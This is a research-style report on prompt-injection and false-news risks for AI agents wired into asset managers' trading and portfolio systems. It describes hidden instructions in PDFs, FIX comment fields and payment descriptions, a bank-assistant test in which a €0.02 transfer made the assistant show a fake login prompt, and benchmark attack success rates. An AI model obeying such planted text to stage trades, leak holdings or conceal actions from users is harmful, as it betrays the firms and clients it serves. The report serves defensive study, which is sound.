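# Security of AI agents connected to trading and portfolio systems in asset management

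## How an investment decision becomes a trade, and where AI agents connect

Asset managers invest money for pension funds, insurers and individual savers. They use specialised software to record what each fund owns, work out what it should own and send orders to brokers. In the last few years, the companies that sell this software have added assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The early assistants answered questions. Newer products, which the industry calls agents, can work through several steps on their own and use other programs.

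An AI agent connected to trading or portfolio systems often reads text from outside the firm, such as broker research and email, and also has access to confidential holdings or systems that place orders. Anyone who can influence that text may be able to influence the agent, and through it the holdings or orders. The potential damage depends on where in the trading process the agent connects.

### The path of one order

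A hypothetical fund owns $1 billion of shares and has one portfolio manager and one trader. On Monday morning the manager decides to raise the fund's stake in an engineering company from 1% of the fund to 3%. The shares cost $50 each, so the fund needs to buy 400,000 of them for $20 million.

The manager works in the portfolio management system, which holds the fund's positions, cash and target weights, along with risk measures the software calculates from them. The manager can simulate the purchase there before committing to it. For example, Charles River, a State Street company whose software is used by about 300 investment managers, offers "what-if" simulations. The system draws on a master record of positions and cash, which vendors call the investment book of record.

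The order management system (OMS) turns the decision into an order, such as one to buy 400,000 shares of a company for a particular fund at no more than a set price. It then checks the order against the fund's rules, which come from regulators, the firm and the client. A rule might cap the fund's stake in any one company, or forbid tobacco shares. Charles River's software can run these checks in what-if simulations, before, during and after a trade, and in batches. The OMS also records who approved what. In a firm with many funds, it holds every open order for every client, which makes it the best single place to learn what the firm is about to buy.

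The order then passes to the execution management system (EMS), where the trader decides how to buy. An order for 400,000 shares may be a large part of a day's trading in the stock, and showing it all at once would push the price up. So the trader splits it among brokers, venues and trading algorithms, sometimes over several days. The EMS holds live prices, the unfilled part of each order and a record of the purchases so far.

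Some firms run the OMS and EMS as one product. In A-Team Insight's *The Great Convergence*, a survey of vendors' opinions, Dan Enstedt of the trading software company FlexTrade says "long-only" managers, who buy shares but do not bet on falling prices, generally want the systems separate because an EMS has to change faster to keep up with brokers' new algorithms. He says hedge funds want everything in one place, mainly to get a single view of risk. Separate systems can also come from different companies. On 1 September, BlackRock (2026) announced a partnership that lets clients of Aladdin, its investment platform, access an EMS made by another firm, Adroit. A manager with a separate EMS can add a second check there, but also has another connection to protect.

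Orders leave the firm in a standard message format called FIX. Salomon Brothers and Fidelity developed it in the 1990s, according to *The Buy-side Trading Desk of the Future*, a TradingTech Insight white paper that the exchange and data group LSEG commissioned. The EMS sends the broker a NewOrderSingle message that gives the share, the direction, the quantity and any price limit. The broker runs its own checks, works the order in the market and sends back ExecutionReport messages as the purchases happen.

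Sending that outgoing message is the step that matters most for security. Until then, staff can delete the order at no cost. Once the broker has filled the order, the fund owns the shares and usually has to sell them at the current market price to undo a mistake, because exchanges cancel completed trades only in narrow cases of obvious error.

The remaining steps are bookkeeping, but mistakes in them can be expensive. If a manager bought the same stock for three funds, the OMS has to allocate the shares among them by a fixed rule. In the United States, the trade settles one business day after it is made, when the fund's custodian (the bank that holds its assets) pays for and receives the shares. Sometimes the parties' records disagree about an account or a quantity. BlackRock describes managers, brokers and custodians resolving these exceptions together so that fewer settlements fail. By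 the end of the process, several companies therefore hold client and account details.

Some orders on this path already go through without a person handling them. Charles River sells automation for what it calls "no touch" trades, and one of its clients, a manager of bonds and alternative investments, automated 40% of its currency trade tickets. Staff write the rules for this automation in advance. The same order always gets the same treatment, and the text of an email cannot change it.

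### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot look up a position or place an order. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop until a task is finished. The model reads the task and requests data or an action through a tool call, a structured message containing the name of a program and the values to pass to it, such as "read positions" and a fund number. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

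*KCx Integrates Proprietary Data into FlexTrade’s AI Assistant, FlxAI* (Smith, 2025) gives an example of a single turn of this loop. A trader asks FlxAI for KCx's forecast of the day's closing volume. KCx is the execution arm of the broker Kepler Cheuvreux. FlxAI translates the question into a command for KCx's application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which one program uses another. KCx returns its figures, and FlxAI presents them in plain English next to the trader's orders.

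The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives developers a common way to connect models to tools, replacing the separate connection they used to write for each pairing. The owner of a system publishes a list of tools with a description of each, and any agent that supports the protocol can find and call them. A-Team Insight's *FINBOURNE Integrates Agentic AI via MCP to Enable Secure, Real-Time Investment Operations* describes how the investment data company FINBOURNE used MCP to connect Anthropic's model Claude to live positions, transactions and accounting balances. FINBOURNE's chief executive, Tom McHugh, argues that "probably correct" is not good enough in finance, and that models become usable when they act as translators that call deterministic programs, with access rights and an audit trail built in.

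McHugh's argument works well against a model that makes up a number, since the number now comes from the books, but less well against a model that somebody has manipulated. The deterministic program will carry out any well-formed request, no matter who is behind it, and the request will look like all the others in the audit trail.

The loop passes the user's question, a research note, an email and the result of the last tool call to the model as one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. An attacker can therefore manipulate the agent by placing instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. Sometimes the attacker types them to the model directly. The greater worry for an asset manager is indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are inside something the agent reads for an honest user.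 For example, a sentence in a broker's PDF might tell the agent to add a certain small company to the day's purchases.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority tricks it into using it. One of the vendors' standard assurances, that agents are limited to their user's permissions, addresses only part of this problem. *Agentic AI delivers most when grounded on shared data*, by Ethiraj of the investment software company SimCorp, explains that agents on SimCorp's platform can act only on data that their user has permission to access. This stops a junior analyst from using an agent to look into funds the analyst isn't authorized to see. But an attacker who steers a portfolio manager's agent gains the manager's permissions, even when the restriction works as designed.

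### Four levels of access

Read-only access, the lowest level an agent can have, lets it view data but not change it. This access is still very useful to an attacker. If the agent can send text out in any way, such as by replying to an email or requesting a web address, an attacker may be able to make it leak the data it sees, which is called exfiltration. Even if the agent cannot send anything out, an attacker can distort the summaries it writes that managers act on.

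An agent may also draft proposals, such as a list of suggested trades that a person must then enter or import. An attacker who manipulates the agent can influence what the manager considers. No trade happens unless the manager agrees, but a planted suggestion will have the same format and confident tone as the legitimate ones.

Staging goes further, because the agent creates the order in the OMS with every field filled in, and the order waits there until a person or a rule releases it. An attacker who controls the agent then needs only one approval to get a trade, and the approver sees a finished ticket that has passed its compliance check. Passing the check is little assurance that the order is correct, since buying 400,000 shares of the wrong company may break no rule. Release by rule needs particular attention. If a firm has set its OMS to release small orders automatically, as with no-touch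 trades, an agent that stages a small order has in effect sent it, even if the product description calls the feature staging.

If an agent has permission to send orders, an attacker who controls it can place trades. The loss then depends on the limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a maximum order size, and on how long it takes somebody to notice the attack.

Some powers fall outside this scale. Medan Gabbay, chief executive of the trading software firm Quod Financial, told A-Team Insight that his company was working on a language model that turns a plain sentence into an automated rule for routing orders. An agent with that power would determine where other people's orders go, possibly for months, without needing to create an order itself. An attacker who can watch or profit from a particular venue might prefer that to a single trade. A firm that grades its agents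 only by their access to orders would miss this power.

### What firms have connected by late 2026

Vendors tend to describe planned features and existing products in the same tense, so it can be hard to tell from their pages which features exist. Adoption figures also need careful reading. Deutsche Börse's *More than Two-thirds of Investment Managers Prominently Using AI* (2026) reports that 70% of investment firms use AI to support the front office, where managers choose investments and trade. The figure comes from a survey of 200 executives by SimCorp, a Deutsche Börse subsidiary that sells such AI, and "support" could mean as little as using a chatbot. *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* (Graham, 2026) describes agentic features as becoming common in the workflow tools of capital markets. Most of the agentic features that firms document as live are used for some form of reading.

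The best-known example is Asimov, a research platform at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock's chief operating officer, Rob Goldstein, told investors in June 2025 that the firm was using Asimov in its fundamental equity business, where agents scan research notes, company filings and emails overnight for insights about portfolios, according to Bloomberg Tax's *BlackRock Has Built an AI Analyst, ‘Asimov,’ to Scour Filings* (2025). Global Trading's *BlackRock jumps on agentic AI trend* (2025) contrasts Asimov with Bloomberg's then new document search and analysis feature, which leaves more of the work to people. It also reports that BlackRock declined to add to Goldstein's statement. Asimov is an internal system, and Goldstein described its agents only as reading material. However, that material includes inbound email, and the agents' output reaches portfolio managers.

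BlackRock has moved more slowly for its clients. Microsoft reports that BlackRock launched eFront Copilot, an assistant for private-market investments, in 2023. BlackRock later launched Aladdin Copilot, an assistant inside Aladdin itself, which the Swiss business school IMD mentions in a review of the firm's use of AI. Agents that do more appear to be still on the way. According to WatersTechnology's *BlackRock Aladdin prioritizing semantic layer for agentic AI* (24 September 2026), Aladdin is working on semantics, roughly a shared set of meanings for its data, before it rolls out AI for a variety of tasks.

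SimCorp is further along. Clients could already use its portfolio management agent as a standalone product in April, when SimCorp's *Introducing Agent Launchpad* (2026) announced a wider system for agents from SimCorp, its partners and its clients to work together. SimCorp expected the first clients to get access to that system during the year. Ethiraj says the first agents are live with clients and the rest are being deployed through 2026. The agents read positions and exposures from the investment book of record, and people remain involved "at every consequential decision point". According to SimCorp's *scaling agentic AI with orchestration*, the company is also building a layer that coordinates the agents and supports MCP.

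None of these SimCorp announcements mentions order entry, and in September SimCorp (2026) still described its front-office AI as decision support. But the first partner agent, from the research company Orbit, brings news, broker research and regulatory information into SimCorp's workflows. By design, outside text and fund positions will then be on the same platform.

FlexTrade's FlxAI also reads data, as Smith described it in May 2025, with links to other companies' agents planned for later. Charles River's product documents describe automated trading at length but don't mention an AI agent. FINBOURNE's integration comes closer to acting. A-Team Insight reports that agents can carry out real-time actions, subject to checks on access rights, but doesn't specify whether these include creating an order.

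The fullest account of an agent entering orders is a forecast in the white paper that LSEG commissioned. A trader types an instruction to buy $50 million against Mexican pesos with little market impact. An "agentic overlay" then decides whether to ask dealers for quotes or use an algorithm, picks the venue and records the trade. TradingTech Insight insists that the overlay is not theoretical, but it names no live product and calls the trading desk it describes a vision. When TradingTech Insight's publisher polled practitioners at a conference, a third expected AI to take over core trading functions within five years, and two-thirds thought this would never fully happen.

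The same paper describes letting each firm set how much human involvement it wants by instrument, order size and market conditions, and suggests that heads of trading will relax those settings as they grow comfortable. Comfort is a poor reason to relax them because it comes from a run of ordinary days, which doesn't show how the agent behaves under attack.

None of these companies documents a live product in which an agent sends institutional orders unattended, but such systems may exist. FlexTrade's description is more than a year old, and the evidence above doesn't establish what Bloomberg's order management software can do. The APIs needed to connect an agent are also available. Enstedt says clients expect to do through an API whatever they can do on screen, including managing orders. Ovidiu Campean of LSEG describes clients using APIs to read positions and to send and change orders with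 their own logic. BlackRock offers Aladdin clients APIs that can write and modify data as well as retrieve it. A hedge fund with a few developers could connect an agent to such APIs and would have no reason to publicise it.

Still, vendors consistently say in public that people will make the decisions. Trading Technologies, which sells to banks and brokers, maintains that no firm wants to leave trading decisions to a machine, and that AI will make suggestions while the trader decides. Vendors take the same position in the neighbouring business of advising private clients. On 14 September Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors, which connects to software from BlackRock, Charles Schwab and others, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets financial advisers with new Claude tool*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Targets Financial Advisors With New Claude Tool* reports that the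 product can see client balances, positions and transactions held at Schwab, and asks for the adviser's explicit permission before it acts. Retail brokers' agent products are a separate case and have their own limits.

### The example fund and its likely attackers

The invented $1 billion fund now has an agent that reads broker research and the portfolio manager's email, sees the fund's holdings and pending orders, and can stage orders in the OMS. The trader must release each order. The agent's reading function resembles Asimov and SimCorp's portfolio agent. None of the vendors above documents this kind of order staging as live, though a firm could build it on their APIs today.

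An attacker might want to profit from a position bought beforehand. Suppose a small company's shares trade about $5 million a day. The attacker quietly buys $1 million of them, then plants text that leads the agent to stage a $10 million purchase, equal to 1% of the fund. If the trader releases the order and the buying lifts the price by 5%, the attacker can sell for a gain of up to $50,000. The fund pays, on average, perhaps half of that rise, so it loses about $250,000 once the price falls back. The attacker's gain goes to a brokerage account with no visible link to the fund. The same $10 million purchase would hardly move the shares of a very large company, so the risk lies mainly in a portfolio's holdings of small companies.

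An attacker can profit by stealing the fund's trading intentions, without placing a false order. The engineering purchase from Monday may take two days to complete, and someone who learns of it early can buy first and sell to the fund as it buys. If that raises the fund's average price by 0.5%, the $20 million order costs an extra $100,000. A rival trader could use the information directly, and a thief who doesn't trade could sell it. This attack is also the easiest to overlook. Large orders often get worse prices than the trader hoped for, and nobody reports that as a crime, so the thief can do the same with the next order.

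Criminals who steal client names, account numbers and bank details can sell them, use them for fraud, or threaten to publish them unless the firm pays. In the example fund, most of this data is in the manager's email, so an agent with no access to orders could still expose it.

A saboteur wants the firm to lose money or stop trading, and might be a former employee with a grudge or a group working for a hostile state. Unlike someone attacking for profit, a saboteur doesn't have to keep the planted order plausible or hide the money afterwards. Investigators who look for whoever made money from a strange trade will find nobody, and by then the fund will own the shares. A cap on the size of the damage is therefore more useful protection than tracing who profited.

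These attackers can all begin without breaking into the fund's network. Anyone who has the manager's email address can send text to the agent. Getting text into broker research is harder because the attacker has to compromise or impersonate a broker, or plant the text in a document that the broker will quote.

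## Instructions hidden in research documents and data fields

Suppose the example fund receives a broker's PDF about the engineering company on Monday morning, and someone other than the broker's analyst has added an instruction for any AI agent that reads the file. The instruction is in transparent text, so the portfolio manager will never see it. Several ordinary programs, all working as designed, can then turn it into an action.

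### From a planted sentence to a tool call

The mail server delivers the PDF to a mailbox the agent can read. When the manager asks for a summary of the morning's research, the agent fetches the file with a tool call.

A PDF stores each character with its position, size, colour and opacity, which a viewer uses to draw the page. Simple text-extraction software keeps the characters and drops most of the rest, so a sentence in transparent letters, in tiny type or beyond the edge of the page comes out looking like any other. The file also carries metadata, such as keywords and comments, which some extraction programs include. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a brief from the security company Trend Micro, describes ChatGPT acting on text formatted as hidden in a Word file. It also shows the model GPT-4o extracting words from an image that looks blank to a person. GPT-4o is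 an old model by now, but software usually extracts a document's text before the model receives anything, so a newer model can get the same hidden sentence.

The agent's software then adds the extracted text to the model's input. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. At step t, the model receives a history hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ}, where x is the user's task, each o is something the agent has observed, such as a document, and each a is an action it has taken. The next action depends on the whole history: aₜ = A(hₜ). The planted sentence is part of one of the o's, and nothing in the formula stops it from affecting the action as x does.

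Developers try to distinguish instructions from data by labeling each part of the input with a role, such as "user" for the person's request or "tool result" for returned data, and training models to give these roles different authority. But the model receives the labels in the same sequence as everything else, and training gives it only a tendency to respect them. Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Engineers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation inside it, although designers can build some of it around the model.

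Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document would not work well either. A manager may ask the agent to deal with an email from the custodian, and the useful response is to follow the instructions in the email. So the model has to infer which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker can forge the context it uses to do so.

Malicious instructions are often made to look like routine work. In *LivePI*, a set of injection tests, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) put the harmful request at the end of an otherwise normal checklist, invented a trail of approvals for it, or presented it as routine maintenance by trusted software. At an asset manager, a natural disguise would be a compliance notice or a record that the investment committee has already agreed to a trade.

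If the disguise works, the model produces a tool call. In the example fund, the call might stage an order for a small company's shares or search the pending orders. Ordinary software carries out the call because it is well formed and within the manager's permissions. The result is then added to the agent's history, so the agent can continue to a second harmful step, such as emailing what it found. The agent can still write a good summary of the research, which is all the manager asked for and may be all the manager looks at.

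### Where outside text enters an asset manager

An attacker can reach the agent through web pages nearly as easily as through the manager's email. Someone with no relationship to the firm can publish a page and wait for the agent to find it in a search, or leave a comment on a page that the agent already visits.

The sender of a pitch deck already has a reason to influence the reader. A company raising money could hide an instruction in its deck telling the agent to describe it as low risk. The instruction need not trigger a tool call, because a slightly more favorable summary could be enough to persuade the analyst to take a meeting. This would be hard to detect afterwards, since favorable summaries of pitch decks are normal.

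Company filings are better protected against hidden instructions, at least in the United States, where executives certify annual reports and face legal liability for them. A large company would be reckless to plant an instruction in one, but the format would allow it. American annual reports are web pages with machine-readable tags, and they can include a section that a browser doesn't display. An agent that works from the raw file receives text that an analyst reading the page doesn't see.

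An instruction is easier to hide in the transcript of an earnings call than in the call itself, where everybody would hear it. The transcript passes through a transcription company and often through websites that republish it, and any of them could add a line. Broker research also passes through others besides the analyst, including designers and distribution platforms.

The least obvious place to hide instructions is in the data itself. FIX messages consist mostly of codes and numbers, but the standard also has a free-text field, where a broker can explain, for instance, why it rejected an order. Its designers meant the field for people to read. If a trader asks an agent why an order failed, the agent passes the broker's comment to the model with everything else. To hide instructions there, an attacker would have to control a broker's system or get a broker to pass text along, which is much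 harder than sending an email. But the firm's email filter will not examine the field, and staff have little reason to suspect it. Settlement messages and client records have similar free-text fields.

All of these channels can also carry plausible false news that contains no instructions. Poisoned tool descriptions reach the agent differently, through the software that supplies its tools.

### A tokenized-deposits report and a €0.02 transfer

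In April 2026, readers found hidden instructions in a report on tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits recorded on a blockchain. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin writes that he had recommended the report, by the company RWA.io, to his own readers the day before. Transparent text on the cover and page 9 contained instructions for AI software to present RWA.io as the recommended solution and credit it as the main source of data. Pilsoo Kim, a researcher at the Korea Financial Telecommunications & Clearings Institute, noticed the text because he had converted the file to plain text for a research database.

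Turrin uploaded the PDF to four assistants and asked for the recommended solution or leading source in the field. SuperGrok, ChatGPT and Claude answered RWA.io, but Claude also warned him that the PDF contained hidden instructions to promote the company. Gemini named Canton Networks, and Turrin could not tell whether it had resisted the instructions or simply had another answer.

Turrin concludes that the instructions worked on two of the four assistants, but his evidence is thin. He asked one question, which he worded to match the planted text, and he doesn't describe testing a clean copy of the report for comparison. The visible text of a report by RWA.io may well make RWA.io look important too, so SuperGrok and ChatGPT might have given the same answer without the planted text.

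The case is better evidence of how hidden instructions reach AI assistants. A professional report on finance circulated with instructions that its readers had missed. The chief executive of its publisher, RWA.io, told Turrin that the company had also been unaware of the text and was tracing its source. Turrin suspects that a contractor who formatted the document added it. If he is right, someone with no access to any reader's systems reached all of their AI assistants by editing one file, and a similar edit could promote a share.

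Turrin suggests asking an AI assistant to scan each document for instructions before using it. That helps, but the assistant reads the planted text during the scan and could follow it. His other suggestion, to compare the extracted text with what appears on the page, is more reliable because a firm can do much of the comparison with ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions in the text. The comparison would not catch an instruction printed visibly on the page, which readers may also miss in a long report.

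The second case, which began with a payment, is a test of Bunq's AI assistant by the security firm Blue41. Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and the assistant in its app answers questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the test in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, which Blue41 published as a case study of its own work.

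The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put their instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, including the description, and passed them to its model. The assistant then showed the customer a fake request to log in again that looked like it came from the bank. Such a message can mention the customer's real transactions, and it appears inside the bank's app, where people have no reason to look for a forged sender.

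Bunq's filters caught a crude injection. The testers' version passed because it looked like an ordinary payment description when the filter examined it alone. It became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with a question and account data. Vissers and Van hamme discussed several fixes with the bank, such as giving the assistant fewer free-text fields and restricting the links it can show, and they report that Bunq's changes fixed the vulnerability.

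This controlled demonstration showed that the attack was possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work. The attack applies fairly directly to asset managers because the assistant did not need permission to move money; the customer would have supplied the password. An agent with read-only access to a fund's positions could show a portfolio manager the same kind of false login request, next to real holdings that make it convincing.

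### How often the attacks succeed

LivePI resembles office conditions more closely than most tests do. Zhao and colleagues installed OpenClaw, a general-purpose personal agent, on a server with working test accounts for email and chat, a folder of files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They ran 169 attacks against five models and recorded one result for each attack and model. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of the user's inbox and sending cryptocurrency. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the harm occurred. A language model judged this, and the researchers checked records such as sent emails and wallet transactions. The runs in the table had no defences beyond OpenClaw's ordinary restrictions.

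| Where the attack arrived (attacks per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
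| All attacks (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The failures in the first row happened because OpenClaw gave messages from anyone in a group chat the "user" label, while it labelled material from tools as tool results. The models therefore received a stranger's message as if it were a request from the agent's own user, and every model complied every time. Group chat accounted for 15 of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures. In the other channels it failed in 3 of 154 attacks, or about 2%. The software's labelling thus caused far more failures than the model's own errors of judgement. Traders and brokers share chat rooms all day, so a firm that connects an agent to one should find out how the software labels outsiders' messages before comparing models.

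The document row is the closest match to a broker's PDF, and its results range from 0% to 50% depending on the model. These figures may overstate the danger of research notes, because the planted file was a list of tasks to hand over, and an agent has more reason to act on such a list than on a paragraph about operating margins.

Zhao and colleagues also added a filter on incoming text and a set of rules that checked each tool call before it ran. This combination stopped every attack in tests with GPT-5.3-Codex. They wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tested them only with that model, so they do not claim general protection.

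Press reports in June 2026 about prompt injection of trading agents gave much higher figures. Those reports trace back to *Who Pays the Price?*, in which Wang and colleagues tested online shopping agents rather than trading agents. They built a set of attacks called StakeBench around a working copy of an online store. The attacker could write only what a reviewer or seller could, such as product reviews and descriptions. The researchers paired two browser agents with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and ran 3,168 attacks. Indirect injection succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the pairing.

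Those percentages are not a reliable estimate of the risk to an order management system. The models date from 2025, and a shopping agent has to act on what strangers write about products, while a firm can decide which outside text reaches an agent that stages orders. The researchers also selected their test attacks by trying candidates on other models and keeping those that worked reliably. Attacks aimed at the shopper succeeded about half the time and mostly left the shopper's own task intact, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would miss them. The same problem probably applies to trading, where a trader who asked for ten staged orders and got ten correct ones could overlook a small eleventh.

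In *“Safe” LLMs, Unsafe Agents*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces, including finance. Across five models and 2,520 trials, attacks succeeded between 40% and 75% of the time. The instruction files that extend what an agent can do were more dangerous than email and web pages, so the success rates partly reflect tampering with the agent's own files.

By contrast, Willison (2026) reports a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an OpenClaw agent to reveal a secret by emailing it, and none succeeded. The agent, set up by Fernando Irarrázaval, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against acting on email content. In LivePI, the same model failed once in 50 email attacks. The two results are compatible, given that Irarrázaval's agent had rules written for this threat and only one secret to protect. But an agent that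 has to stage orders based on research can't simply refuse to act on what it reads.

### Developers' own tests

Model developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. For several years, they and outside researchers relied on benchmarks such as AgentDojo (2024). *IPIGuard* (2025) describes AgentDojo as having 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat systems, with 629 test cases. VentureBeat reports that Meta's protective software cut the attack success rate on this benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%, a figure that measures the software rather than any particular model. New models now score too well on older tests for the results to distinguish between them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have retired some of these tests.

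Both companies now use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One template, which presented the agent with a fake control panel, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring, so its warnings call for some caution, but the AI companies use its attacks to evaluate their own products.

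Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the results on Gray Swan's attacks in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. According to TechFeed, the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and controlling a computer screen. Anthropic says it tested the final model with safeguards included unless the card notes otherwise.

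The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, though it is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The article also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

OpenAI's newer model has also improved. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that the attack success rate in the company's internal test of indirect injection fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generates those attacks, and OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the test partly measures how well the model has learned to resist that particular attacker. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, with safeguards switched on, attackers succeeded against GPT-6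 Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Both companies used Gray Swan attacks and allowed 15 attempts, but they selected different attacks. For the same reason, comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% does not establish that Opus 5 is four times as safe. The improvements within each company's own test are more trustworthy, and both are large.

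How an agent operates other software can matter as much as the choice of model. According to SuperAlign's summary of Anthropic's earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers failed even with 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding setup. When the same model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, they succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, with safeguards on. Newer models do better, but a firm whose OMS lacks a convenient API may be tempted to let an agent click through the screens. The firm should first ask for test results from that setup.

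None of these tests included an order management system, a compliance check or a trader who has to release an order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in real use. An institutional agent may have fewer tools than OpenClaw, which lowers the risk, but it has access to far more money than a small test wallet holds.

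### From a success rate to a risk

Anthropic has published a success rate of about 1% for an attacker who combines known techniques and adapts them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. If an attacker sends 300 emails to the example fund's agent, and each independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 95%.

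The 300 must be attacks, because the 0.5% success rate applies only to inputs that carry a hidden instruction. Dziemian applies this rate to agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day, but nearly all of those inputs are harmless, so far fewer than 0.5% of them would be successful attacks. A fund that nobody targets can use agents to read research all year without an incident of this kind.

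The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. An average of 1% could mean that every agent follows the injected instructions 1% of the time, or that one agent in a hundred always follows them and the rest never do. In the second case, sending the same email 300 times to an agent picked at random still succeeds only 1% of the time. Actual results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The gap at a hundred attempts suggests that the model was much more resistant in some situations than in others.

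Attackers also learn, which raises the risk. In Gray Swan's competition, people kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate. Someone who emails an asset manager usually can't see how the agent responded, but can test attacks on the same model until one works. Testing on a different model can work too. Dziemian reports that attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. The first malicious email a fund receives may therefore have a much better than 1% chance of succeeding.

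Sending many emails can also work against an attacker, so a careful attacker would send only one. Three hundred-odd emails to one portfolio manager may attract attention, and in Irarrázaval's challenge Google suspended the agent's account because so many messages were arriving.

The dependence matters most when many firms receive the same document. A broker may send one report to 300 asset managers, and many of their agents may run on the same few models, perhaps through the same vendor's platform. If a planted instruction has a 1% chance of working on that setup, it will usually fail everywhere. When it works, it may work at many firms on the same morning, and they could all stage purchases of the same small company's stock.

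## False news that carries no instruction

In information injection, an attacker gives the agent false but plausible facts instead of instructions, and the agent works out the harmful action by itself. Suppose the broker's PDF on the engineering company falsely states, in ordinary visible type, that police arrested the chief executive overnight. A model trained to distrust commands in documents won't find one in that sentence, and the fund also wants its agent to notice arrests.

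The agent can follow all its rules and still do what the attacker wants. Making it less willing to act on news would protect it but would also make it react less to real news, such as an arrest, and reacting to news is much of the reason for connecting it.

### The 2013 Associated Press hoax

On 23 April 2013, attackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones index fell 143 points, about 1%, and quickly recovered. Nearly all American markets dropped within three minutes, and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to the Reuters data in Daily Maverick (2013).

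The tweet contained no instruction to sell. Investors decided to do that themselves, as they would have after a true report. The attackers needed the AP's reputation and got it by breaking into its Twitter account, but they could use it only briefly. AP staff disclosed the breach within 10 minutes and Twitter suspended the account after 15, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

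### An attacker who can only post

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who has only a public account on a platform such as X. This attacker knows nothing about the agent's model or prompt, has no money to trade with and cannot break into a news agency.

Wang and Saxena attacked a 130-line agent that calls GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now old OpenAI model, once for each decision. The model is prompted to trade with the trend. It receives a stock's price, some technical indicators, the agent's position and cash, and a block of news. It returns buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. Wang and Saxena ran the agent on 15 American stocks, including Apple, Exxon Mobil and Micron, using real market data and simulated trades. Their experiments produced about 10,000 decisions in total.

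For each stock, they first recorded the agent's decision without any planted text, d₀. They then added the text and ran the agent R times, which gave the decisions d₁ to d_R. The attack success rate (ASR) for that text and stock is

ASR = (1/R) × Σᵣ 1[dᵣ ≠ d₀]

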